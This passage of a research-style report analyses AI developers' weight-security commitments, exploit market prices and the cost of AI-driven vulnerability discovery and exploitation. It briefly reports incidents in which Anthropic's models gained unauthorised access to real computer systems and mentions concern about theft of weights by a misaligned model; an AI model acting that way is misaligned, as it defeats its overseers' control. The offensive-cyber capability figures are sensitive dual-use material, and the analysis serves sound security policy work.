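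SL4 also looks low for a model that automates AI research. Stealing the first such model would surely be among an intelligence service's few top priorities. That would make it an OC5 operation, but SL4 is meant to stop only operations up to OC4. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it describes its requirements as "roughly in line with" SL4 and adds that they should match the strongest plausible attackers.

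The policy makes an unusual exception to that rule. A developer would not have to defend its weights against a rival if both were under a credible safety regime for the whole industry. The exception follows from the policy's focus on catastrophe, since a rival with equally good safeguards would not make one much more likely by stealing the model. A company worried about its trade secrets would still consider that rival a threat.

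Anthropic kept binding commitments for two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation. It has not committed to SL4 for the most likely case, which falls between these two and in which several developers are close together and at least one has poor security.

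The collective action argument has some force when applied to stolen weights. A thief who wants a dangerous model can go to the developer with the worst security, so one company's excellent defences may only redirect the theft. But this is much less true of the company with the best model, because no other developer has that model to steal. Security also costs money and slows researchers down, but unlike a pause in training, it protects the company's own investment, so a developer has reasons to pay for it even if its rivals do not. The argument seems to justify giving up a promise to stop work better than it justifies giving up a promise to reach SL4.

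The four updates between April and July 2026 left this arrangement in place. No entry in Anthropic's change log adds or removes a kind of attacker. The updates clarified the thresholds for weapons and automated research, changed the rules for publishing and reviewing reports, and gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. Version 3.4 also tightened one internal practice. Anthropic used to share its full risk assessments with all staff who had regular clearance, but now has to share the unredacted versions with at least 200 staff. Its reasons included the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

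### If the same attackers become stronger

Anthropic addresses stronger attackers in three places in version 3.4. It expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for models that help with known weapons, "although we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". For models that could help develop new weapons, it says the right level of security "depends on the capabilities of the strongest and most plausible threat actors". For automated research, it recommends security requirements "calibrated to defend against the strongest plausible threat actors".

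Anthropic has considered the problem, but two of the three passages are recommendations to the industry, and the one in the company's own plan is a disclaimer. Version 3.4 does not require the company to review or raise its security when criminals gain an ability that only states used to have.

Every threshold depends on what Anthropic's models can do, and the company no longer has even a watch list for cyber operations. A model that finds zero-days cheaply could make thousands of outsiders more dangerous to Anthropic without crossing any of the four thresholds. Anthropic has other ways to deal with such a model, including restricting who may use it, but those restrictions don't help if attackers use someone else's model.

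The new policy would cope better with cheap exploits than the old one in one respect. Anthropic decided that lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and that developers should instead have to argue that their systems are safe and specify from whom. For a model that helps with known weapons, the recommended argument covers "relatively small teams" that might steal it, such as the eight-person gang. Once such a team can steal the weights with an AI-built exploit chain, the argument fails, whatever the team's budget. Nobody has to decide whether the chain is novel or whether the team is state-backed. This makes the new policy clearer than the 2025 list, though it commits Anthropic to less.

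New evidence about attackers could influence the policy through Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards in place, discuss their effectiveness and state whether Anthropic believes it is meeting the recommended standards. If criminals were routinely using zero-days against technology companies, Anthropic would find it hard to discuss effectiveness honestly without mentioning this.

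Anthropic has planned more concretely for stronger attackers in the case of jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of completed or changed goals, includes one from February 2026 based on the concern that Anthropic might need to stop people more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. The goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which might keep it ahead even of state-sponsored teams. Anthropic then compared an automated system with the results of bounties run between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early. A policy on weight theft could also set a target with a named group of attackers, a way to measure them and a date. Like everything on Anthropic's roadmap, though, the jailbreak target was a goal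 and not a commitment.

### Other developers and other ways of naming an attacker

The other large developers' 2025 frameworks covered this subject more briefly. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic issued five versions in the first seven months of 2026), so the wording below may have changed.

In its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly. It recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. It also warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too, an idea that Anthropic made central to its policy a few months later.

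xAI, in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, stated that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 took another approach. If a model reached the higher risk levels, Meta would restrict it to a small group of people and protect it from hacking and exfiltration. At the highest level it would also stop development, but it qualified the promise of protection with the words "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

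OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defined two levels of model capability. It required safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and during development as well for those at the "Critical" level. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A developer can define the attackers it promises to stop by their identity, techniques or resources, and a fall in exploit prices affects each kind of promise differently. xAI defines them by identity. A criminal who buys zero-days is still a non-state actor, so xAI has to stop stronger attackers to keep the same promise. Anthropic's ASL-3 partly defined attackers by technique, so cheaper exploits can move attacks out of its scope, as with the broad state campaigns. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels, which tie its recommendations to attackers'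 resources. A developer following those recommendations has to improve its defences as attackers with the same budget grow stronger, but only if it works from RAND's definitions rather than the 2024 lists of measures.

### What governments ask developers to name

In July 2025 the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their security is meant to stop. The goal has to include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

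The Code leaves the developer a lot of freedom. A company must include states if it expects them to attack, and it is hard to see how a frontier developer could claim that it doesn't. The Code mentions insiders without specifying which employees count, so a definition like Anthropic's footnote might pass. Signatories must also set the goal based on their models' current and likely future capabilities, as in the companies' own frameworks. Developers can choose whether to consider increases in attackers' abilities as well.

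The United States has so far relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan after meeting President Trump in September 2026, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plan centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls", which include monitoring what the models can do. On December 3, government officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding and gives the end of December as the deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

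The control standards could improve the protection of weights if they make each company name the attackers it intends to stop, because an auditor can then test that claim. If they only ask for "robust" controls, a company can pass with whatever controls it already has. The deadlines are also a little awkward, because the companies are to hire their auditors before the standards are due.

### Whether practice matches the promises

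Outsiders have few ways to check a developer's security, partly because publishing the details of its defences would help attackers. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove sensitive material from its public Risk Reports, provided that it discloses each removal. It must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. A separate check, roughly once a year, covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether the results were good, so a company with weak security could pass by holding the right meetings and publishing the right documents.

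In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had broken its own rules several times in the policy's first year. One set of evaluations was three days late, for example, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The admission is a reason to think that the company checks its own compliance, but all the shortfalls concerned model testing, so it doesn't show how well the weights were protected.

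Anthropic's most recent *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is also of limited help here. It opens with a long analysis of what misaligned models might do inside the company. Within that analysis, model weight security takes up less than a page of an appendix, alongside a discussion of the sandboxes that confine models during training. This placement suggests that Anthropic is concerned there with theft by one of its own models, which is a reasonable worry but a different problem from theft by a criminal group with a zero-day.

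Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blamed "a failure of operational security" for incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, so they are only indirect evidence about the defences around the weights. But they do show that a developer with a detailed security policy can misconfigure a system it knows to be dangerous, or let a contractor do so.

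Anthropic has since postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, Johnson (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, whereas Version 2.2 would have made some delays of this kind compulsory until it reached a named standard.

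## What exploit prices measure

RAND gives each class of attacker a budget, which helps defenders only if they know what exploits cost. The top of RAND's price range for a zero-day, $2.5 million, matches an offer from Zerodium, for years the best-known exploit broker. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a notice from the European Union's computer emergency team, reports that Zerodium would pay up to that amount for a full exploit chain against Android phones. If RAND's figure comes from that offer, the top of its range is an old advertised price for exploits against phones, where AI developers do not keep weights.

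### Five figures that pass for a price

Writers use "the price of an exploit" for at least five different things.

| Figure | Who pays | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised maximum | Nobody yet; a broker announces the most it would pay a researcher | The best possible exploit: exclusive, reliable and unknown to the maker |
| Completed sale | A broker, spyware firm or government agency | One particular exploit, on negotiated terms |
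| Bug bounty | The software's maker | A report good enough to fix the flaw |
| Price of access or spyware | A police force, spy agency or criminal | A result, such as a monitored phone, a mailbox or a way into a company's network |
| Discovery cost | Whoever looks for the flaw | A flaw, often without a working exploit |

A broker pays for exclusivity as well as code. When Zerodium published its first price list in 2015, its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, remarked that "the first rule of [the] 0days biz is to never discuss prices publicly". Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* reports that Zerodium insisted on being the only buyer. Exclusivity can double a price. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit against Fortinet's firewalls, or about $60,000 to sell it to only one buyer, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive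 Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices that AI research agents helped to assemble.

Exclusivity is also getting harder to guarantee, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026). D'Antoine, an insider in the trade as chief executive of the security firm Margin Research, thinks buyers can no longer assume that only they and the supplier know about a flaw in software that AI models search heavily. She calls a zero-day in such software a "half-day". It is worth as much as any other zero-day for a short time, but the buyer has to use it quickly. She gives no prices.

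Buyers also pay for reliability, which they can hardly check before buying, because a seller who shows them the exploit has largely given it away. Brokers therefore pay in stages. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites the terms that Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, disclosed at a conference in 2019. Q-recon paid nothing up front, a share after about two weeks of checks, and the rest over three to six months. If the product's maker fixed the flaw in the meantime, the seller presumably lost the remaining instalments.

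Exploits also need upkeep, because any update to the target may break them. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year. Two chains with the same list price can therefore cost their owners very different amounts.

A company that pays a bounty for flaws in its own products wants the exploit to stop working, so it doesn't need the exploit to be maintained. Apple asks researchers for a precise explanation of the flaw and a working exploit. Typical payments are far below the maximum. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million and said it had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, or about $44,000 each. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 people, or about $36,000 per person, regardless of how many flaws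 each person reported.

A researcher may not even be able to claim a posted reward. Since June 2026 Apple has capped the number of reports people can submit and imposed a 30-day cool-off period (9to5Mac, *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*). Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty programme for open-source software. Keverenge (2026) attributes this to a flood of automated submissions, many of them invalid, in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

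Spyware can cost less per victim than the exploit it uses. According to a leaked 2016 price list, NSO Group charged a $500,000 set-up fee plus $650,000 to target ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per phone. That September, Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for a single iPhone exploit chain. NSO could charge so little because it used the same exploits for many customers. The Chinese contractor i-Soon, whose files leaked in 2024, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for access to a mailbox and about $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry. Its customers were paying for access and had little reason to care whether i-Soon got it with an exploit or a stolen password.

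Discovery costs are far lower than exploit prices. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that an AI model found a critical flaw in Chrome for about $4 in September 2026. A finished Chrome exploit chain on a broker's price list costs hundreds of thousands of times as much, but most of that price pays for things the $4 did not cover.

### Sales that somebody confirmed

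In the best-documented recent sale, Peter Williams stole eight exploits between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US and its closest allies. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* and *Confirmed Historical Prices* give the same number and total, and the latter cites the US Justice Department's announcement of his 87-month sentence. It also mentions a $2 million contract from December 2023, so Williams may not have received everything he was promised.

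Williams's eight exploits brought in $162,500 each on average. The $20 million maximum that Operation Zero had publicly offered is a poor comparison, although *Confirmed Historical Prices* calls the 124-fold gap the most important number in the whole subject. Operation Zero's announcement, reproduced in Paganini (2023), *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*, covered everything from single components to full chains for iPhones and Android phones, at prices "from $200,000 up to $20,000,000". Williams's average is just below the bottom of that range. The published accounts do not show that any of the eight was a complete phone chain, and a thief can't shop around for the best price.

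In 2016, by contrast, the FBI paid $900,000 for a tool to get past the passcode of an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting in California. The seller was Azimuth Security, an Australian firm that later became part of Trenchant. The Washington Post revealed its role in 2021. The FBI already had the phone, and Zerodium's standard offer at the time was $500,000 for taking over an iPhone remotely, which is harder, though it had briefly offered $1 million. The FBI thus paid nearly twice a broker's usual maximum for a less powerful tool. It was the final customer, it was in a hurry and it had few sellers to choose from, whereas Zerodium's prices were what a middleman would pay a researcher.

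More ordinary deals came to light in 2015, when someone leaked the files of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. The company had bought three non-exclusive exploits for Adobe's Flash software from a Russian researcher for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. Later that year, Zerodium offered $80,000 for an exclusive one. Hacking Team also haggled the price of an exclusive Adobe Reader exploit down from $100,000 to $80,500, and that of a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000. The Windows exploit gave full rights to an attacker who could already use the machine. In its first price list, Zerodium offered only $50,000 for that type, so the sale price was again higher than the advertised one, probably because Hacking Team was paying a broker's margin.

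*Confirmed Historical Prices* gives a rule of thumb, credited to academic work from 2022, that brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. The rule may be right, but it can't be tested against these sales, because none of them involved a listed product on a broker's listed terms.

Buyers can also value the same exploit very differently. In 2007 the American researcher Charlie Miller described trying to sell one for Linux, the operating system on most servers. One US government agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, but eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

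These sales total about $2.5 million. The US National Security Agency's budget for secretly buying flaws was $25.1 million in 2013 alone, according to a document that Edward Snowden leaked. The public knows about a tiny, unrepresentative part of the market, mostly because somebody was arrested, hacked or willing to talk to a journalist.

A high price at the first sale doesn't guarantee that only rich attackers will ever have an exploit, because it may later be resold or made public. ForkLog describes Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that a US defence contractor probably wrote. One group used it against Ukrainians, and China-based hackers later put it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. A similar kit called DarkSword ended up on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026, where anyone could copy it for free.

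### The public lists, 2015 to 2026

*Confirmed Historical Prices* lists most of the brokers' older offers. The best source for 2026 is TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, from the security company Trend Micro. In April, the company's researchers read the price list of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. The figures for Google's rewards come from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* and Arghire's *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (2026). Apple's latest figures come from MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). A zero-click exploit works without any action by the victim.

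| Date | Who offered it | For what | Advertised maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | Remote iPhone takeover | $500,000, briefly $1 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | Remote iPhone takeover | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click iPhone chain | $2 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click Android chain | $2.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android chain | $20 million |
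| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone / Android / zero-click chain by text message | $7 million / $5 million / $9 million |
| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Full chain through the Telegram app | $4 million |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | iPhone and Android chain | $2.5 million |
| October 2025 | Apple (bounty) | Chain comparable to commercial spyware | $2 million, up from $1 million |
| April 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone / Android | $7 million / $5 million |
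| Spring 2026 | Google (bounty) | Zero-click attack on the security chip in Pixel phones | $1.5 million, up from $1 million |
| Spring 2026 | Google (bounty) | Full Chrome chain | $250,000, unchanged |
| August 2026 | Apple (bounty) | Chain comparable to commercial spyware | $2 million, over $5 million with bonuses |
| November 2026 | Google (bounty) | Full administrative control in Google's cloud | $250,000, new |

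Few of these brokers are useful for comparing prices over time, because they keep disappearing. Zerodium grew out of a French firm, Vupen, and ForkLog says it lost ground in the mid-2020s to richer rivals and to faster updates from Apple and Google. TrendAI now treats Zerodium's price list as historical. The American firm Netragard closed its exploit-buying programme in 2015 after the Hacking Team leak exposed its dealings. Nvwa, a Chinese programme that once published prices, has taken its website down, and new regulations have pushed most other Chinese programmes out of public view. In February 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk. Crowdfense is the only broker here with a public price list from both 2024 and 2026.

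### The trend through 2025 and 2026

Advertised prices for phone exploits stayed the same or rose. Crowdfense's maximum offers for iPhone and Android exploits were the same in April 2026 as in 2024. Its $9 million offer for an exploit chain delivered by text message does not appear in TrendAI's copy of the price list, so Crowdfense may have withdrawn it or TrendAI may have left it out. Apple doubled its top bounty. Google raised three of its rewards for Android devices by 50%, including the one for the security chip, which ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) also reports.

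Operation Zero's phone prices are the exception, and they are hard to trust. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Zelenyuk lowered the $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the TechCrunch article it cites is about a new company that was offering $20 million for tools to hack any smartphone. In March 2025, Operation Zero had advertised $4 million for Telegram exploits alone. It posts such figures on social media at least partly for publicity.

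For browsers, the price depends on whether the seller has a complete chain or a single flaw. Crowdfense still offered up to $3 million for a chain that starts in Chrome on a phone and $3.5 million for one in Apple's Safari, the same as in 2024. Its offer for Chrome on desktop computers was $1.5 million, the same as in 2019. Google also kept its reward for a full Chrome chain at $250,000. But in spring 2026 it cut the base reward for a memory-safety flaw, a common type of programming error, to $500. Researchers complained that some Chrome rewards had fallen tenfold. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google quadrupled the base rates for these flaws in October, which would make the base reward $2,000 if it was still $500 until then. The spring cut in what a maker pays for individual flaws is the clearest price fall in the public record.

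Brokers do sometimes lower their list prices. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for iPhone exploits that need one click from the victim, by $500,000 according to CERT-EU. Zerodium described the change as "in accordance with market trends" in an announcement reproduced by Security Affairs. Crowdfense had not made a similar cut by April 2026, which is some evidence that its buyers still wanted these exploits at the old prices.

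Crowdfense's list is not strong evidence. TrendAI labels it as the firm's 2024 programme, so Crowdfense may have left an old web page online. A broker can also turn away sellers or offer them less without changing its published list. A bigger problem is that the list was read too early to reflect the recent fall in the cost of finding flaws. In Xint's test, the flaw that cost $4 to find in September 2026 had cost $43 in July, and no model had found it in May. The newer prices all come from makers' bounties.

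Criminal adverts are more recent but even less reliable. In April 2026 a seller asked $17,000 for an exclusive iPhone exploit chain and as little as $900 for a non-exclusive copy, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). Crowdfense was offering about 400 times the exclusive price for the best iPhone chains. A seller with a real chain would have had good reason to go to a broker instead, so the advert is more likely a fraud than a sign that prices have collapsed.

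Prize money at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, could mislead in the same way. It fell from $1.88 million in 2021 to about $140,000 in 2026, but China's police ministry now runs the contest in near secrecy and skipped it in several of the intervening years. The smaller prizes probably reflect how the state now collects exploits rather than what they are worth.

### Servers, cloud software and logins

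An attacker who wants model weights has to get past network equipment, servers, the software that divides each server among users, and login systems. TrendAI's copy of the Crowdfense list includes prices for exploits against some of these.

| Target | Crowdfense's maximum, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain (for comparison) | $7 million |
| Apache and Microsoft IIS web servers | $500,000 |
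| Breaking out of a virtual machine run by VMware or Microsoft's Hyper-V | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange mail servers, SharePoint and SAP business software | $250,000 |
| Firewalls and other network devices from Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix or SonicWall | $100,000 |
| Full rights on a Linux machine that the attacker can already use | $100,000 |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and cloud companies rely on the isolation between these machines to keep customers apart. Crowdfense's top price for an exploit that breaks this isolation is one-fourteenth of its top price for an iPhone exploit. Its top price for a firewall exploit is one-seventieth of the iPhone price.

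TrendAI argues that exploits for network devices are "significantly underpriced" for the access they give, since one can get a spy into hundreds of organisations. It thinks state hackers favour them because they are cheap enough to lose. TrendAI sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the argument, but the gap on Crowdfense's list is real. The list doesn't explain the gap. Exploits for these devices may be easy to find, or Crowdfense's customers may mostly want to read people's phones.

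The broker lists suggest little change in prices for web server exploits. In its last known list, Zerodium offered $200,000 to $500,000 for Apache, IIS and Nginx, and Crowdfense's maximum is also $500,000. For WordPress, the software behind many websites, Zerodium offered $100,000 in 2019 and Crowdfense now offers $500,000. The two brokers have different customers, so neither comparison is a proper price series. Confirmed sales don't help either, because the only one for a server system among the deals described above, Miller's Linux exploit, is almost 20 years old.

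RAND's budget for an operation at the level of a crime syndicate, $1 million, would not cover an iPhone chain, but it would cover two of the top server exploits or ten firewall exploits. An operation with RAND's $10,000 budget could not buy anything on the list. Both comparisons slightly overstate what an attacker could buy, because Crowdfense's list shows what it pays researchers, and its customers must pay more. Crowdfense also sells only to selected institutions, so a syndicate with enough money would still have to find another seller.

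The exploits sold on criminal markets target software more like the software that protects model weights than the well-known phone exploits do. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports a study by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE of exploit adverts on underground sites from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent of the offers, and Fortinet products and Linux for 7 percent each. In 44 percent, the target was a system that anyone can reach over the internet, and in 34 percent the seller claimed that the attacker would need no login. But sellers claimed that their exploit worked on current software in only a quarter of the adverts, and BI.ZONE did not confirm that any of them worked.

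Asking prices for such exploits seem to be around the level of Crowdfense's firewall offers. The security company Kaspersky found 547 adverts between January 2023 and September 2024, in which exploits for running code remotely were priced at $100,000 on average, according to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*. Kaspersky warned that scams were common. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) records a May 2026 advert asking $80,000 for an exploit against Joomla, a system for running websites, but one advert can't show whether the average has changed.

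Google's new cloud bounty is the public offer that comes closest to covering the systems that hold weights. It pays up to $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control, the kind of access a cloud company's own engineers have. No broker has published a comparable offer. The price lists in TrendAI's survey don't include the management systems of the big cloud companies, login services or the specialised software that runs AI models. This may be because such flaws are hard to sell, since a cloud company runs the service in its own data centres and can fix a flaw for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install a patch.

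Login systems may lack a listed price for the simpler reason that a stolen password does the same job as an exploit. Ellis argues that sensible buyers compare an exploit with the cheapest substitute, and cites the security firm Mandiant, which found in 2025 that break-ins began with an exploit in 33 percent of its investigations and with stolen credentials in 16 percent. Criminals called initial access brokers sell ready-made access to companies, whether through a password or a software flaw. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found higher asking prices on five forums in the second half of 2025. But the sellers had also moved to larger organisations and more valuable industries, so the price of the same kind of access to the same kind of company may not have risen.

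## What it costs to find and exploit a flaw with AI

Exploit brokers' lists show what buyers will pay for an exploit. The cost of making one is separate, and AI is changing it quickly. Published figures range from about $4 to $40,000, largely because they measure different things.

An AI model searches for flaws in separate attempts, or runs, and most runs find nothing serious. The *cost per hit* is the cost of the run that succeeded. The *cost per search* is the cost of all the runs, including the failures. If each run costs *c* dollars and has a probability *p* of finding what the searcher wants, the searcher should expect to pay about *c*/*p* dollars to get the first success. For example, if each run costs $20 and has a one in a thousand chance of success, the cost per hit is $20, but the expected cost per search is $20,000. The searcher has to pay for the failed runs because nobody knows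 beforehand which run will succeed.

Both figures leave out the cost of paying people to choose the target, guide the model and check its results. They usually also leave out the cost of turning a flaw into a working exploit, which can be more than the cost of the search.

### The $50 flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a new Anthropic model had found a flaw in OpenBSD that people had overlooked for 27 years, and that the run that found it cost under $50.

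Many people have repeated that figure as the new price of a zero-day. Live in the Future's *Zero-Day Exploits Used to Cost $2.5 Million*, for example, compares it with Zerodium's old offer for an Android exploit chain and claims a 50,000-fold fall in cost.

But Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report that the whole search took about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD and cost just under $20,000, about 400 times the famous $50 figure. They warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

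The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the full $20,000 shouldn't be attributed to one flaw. If there were 40 findings in all, each cost about $500 on average. But the 27-year-old flaw was the most critical of them, and it only lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. A crash could do a lot of damage to a company that depends on the machine, but it doesn't give the attacker access. A thief trying to break into an OpenBSD system would apparently have spent $20,000 without finding a way in.

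The 50,000-fold figure therefore compares different products as well as using the wrong cost, because Zerodium was offering to pay for lasting control of a phone, not for a crash. Live in the Future also calculates that $100 million would buy 2 million discoveries at $50 each and about 350,000 working exploits. This treats every run as a discovery. It also ignores that later runs increasingly find the same flaws, because a program has a limited number of them.

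A similar search of FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. Mythos Preview found several important flaws, including one that was 16 years old. Carlini and colleagues think the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Anthropic had the source code of both programs, which anyone can download. The model needed no help after the initial request, but Anthropic hired professional contractors to check its reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. In 89 percent of 198 reviewed reports, the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. An attacker could skip much of this checking, at least for flaws that a computer can confirm automatically, but would still need to decide which of several dozen findings to develop further.

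### From a flaw to a working exploit

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, as distinct from finding them.

In Anthropic's own tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a hacked web page, so none of these exploits could have taken over a real user's computer on its own. Anthropic had given the same warning about an earlier exploit by Opus 4.6.

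The clearest figures for the cost of exploitation come from Linux flaws that were already public. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, tried to write an exploit for each, and succeeded with more than half. One exploit cost under $1,000 and took half a day. A harder one, which needed two flaws, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Carlini and colleagues say this kind of work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw.

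Anthropic picked these two exploits to demonstrate what the model could do, so they are not a random sample. Both need a permission that most well-protected machines do not grant. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the flaws, and in a few cases the model referred to published instructions. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because they have seen the model write equally complex exploits for unpublished flaws.

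The two Linux exploits give full control of a machine to someone who can already use it. Breaking in from outside was harder. Mythos Preview scanned Linux several thousand times and found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them. It did succeed with FreeBSD, another operating system for servers. Working for several hours without human help, it wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of certain servers. The 17-year-old flaw was unusually easy to exploit because FreeBSD's normal protections happened not to apply to it. Carlini and colleagues do not give a cost for this exploit, though it would be the most useful one to a thief.

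In a broader test, Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. Ten crashes, or about one in every 700 runs, reached the top grade, in which the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and another earlier model had none. At $20 a run, the average in the OpenBSD search, each top-grade crash would have cost about $14,000. The true cost may be quite different, because the OpenBSD runs were of a different kind.

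### Four firms attack Chrome

Building a full exploit chain against Google's Chrome browser is a much better test of whether AI can produce expensive exploits than causing a single crash. Four security companies, Xint, Hacktron, XBOW and Calif, have published results on Chrome or its code. All four may gain business if customers worry about AI attacks.

VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* gives the figures for Hacktron's first test, and Hacktron's *Security research & insights* gives those for its second. Calif's timeline comes from its *Journey to Root, Episode I*. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes XBOW's chain.

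| Tester, 2026 | Task | AI use | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xint, by May | Find one critical flaw | $350 | 25 hours | Not found |
| Xint, July | Find the same flaw | $43 | – | Found |
| Xint, September | Find the same flaw | $4.24 | 13 minutes | Found |
| Hacktron, April | Build a chain against an outdated version | $2,283 | A week, including about 20 hours of human guidance | Working chain |
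| Hacktron, July | Compare three models at writing exploits | 2.1 billion tokens | – | One model produced a complete chain |
| Calif, March to May | Find flaws and build a chain | – | About two months, then some weeks of tuning | Nearly 100 percent reliable |
| XBOW, August | Find flaws and build a chain | About $40,000 | Six days | Google confirmed it and paid a bounty |

Xint's test is useful for measuring a trend because it kept the target the same and changed only the models. Xint tested seven publicly available models on a real flaw that was not in their training data. Between July and September, the cost of finding it fell about tenfold. The fall since the first attempt is harder to calculate because that attempt failed after spending $350, and nobody knows how much more the model would have needed. The speed of that fall is also uncertain, because Xint dates the failed attempt to May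 in one place and to eight months earlier in another.

The $4.24 is the cost per successful search in code that Xint knew contained a critical flaw. An attacker also has to pay for searches in code that may contain none. The figure is also based on only one flaw, and a model that finds this one in 13 minutes may take days to find another.

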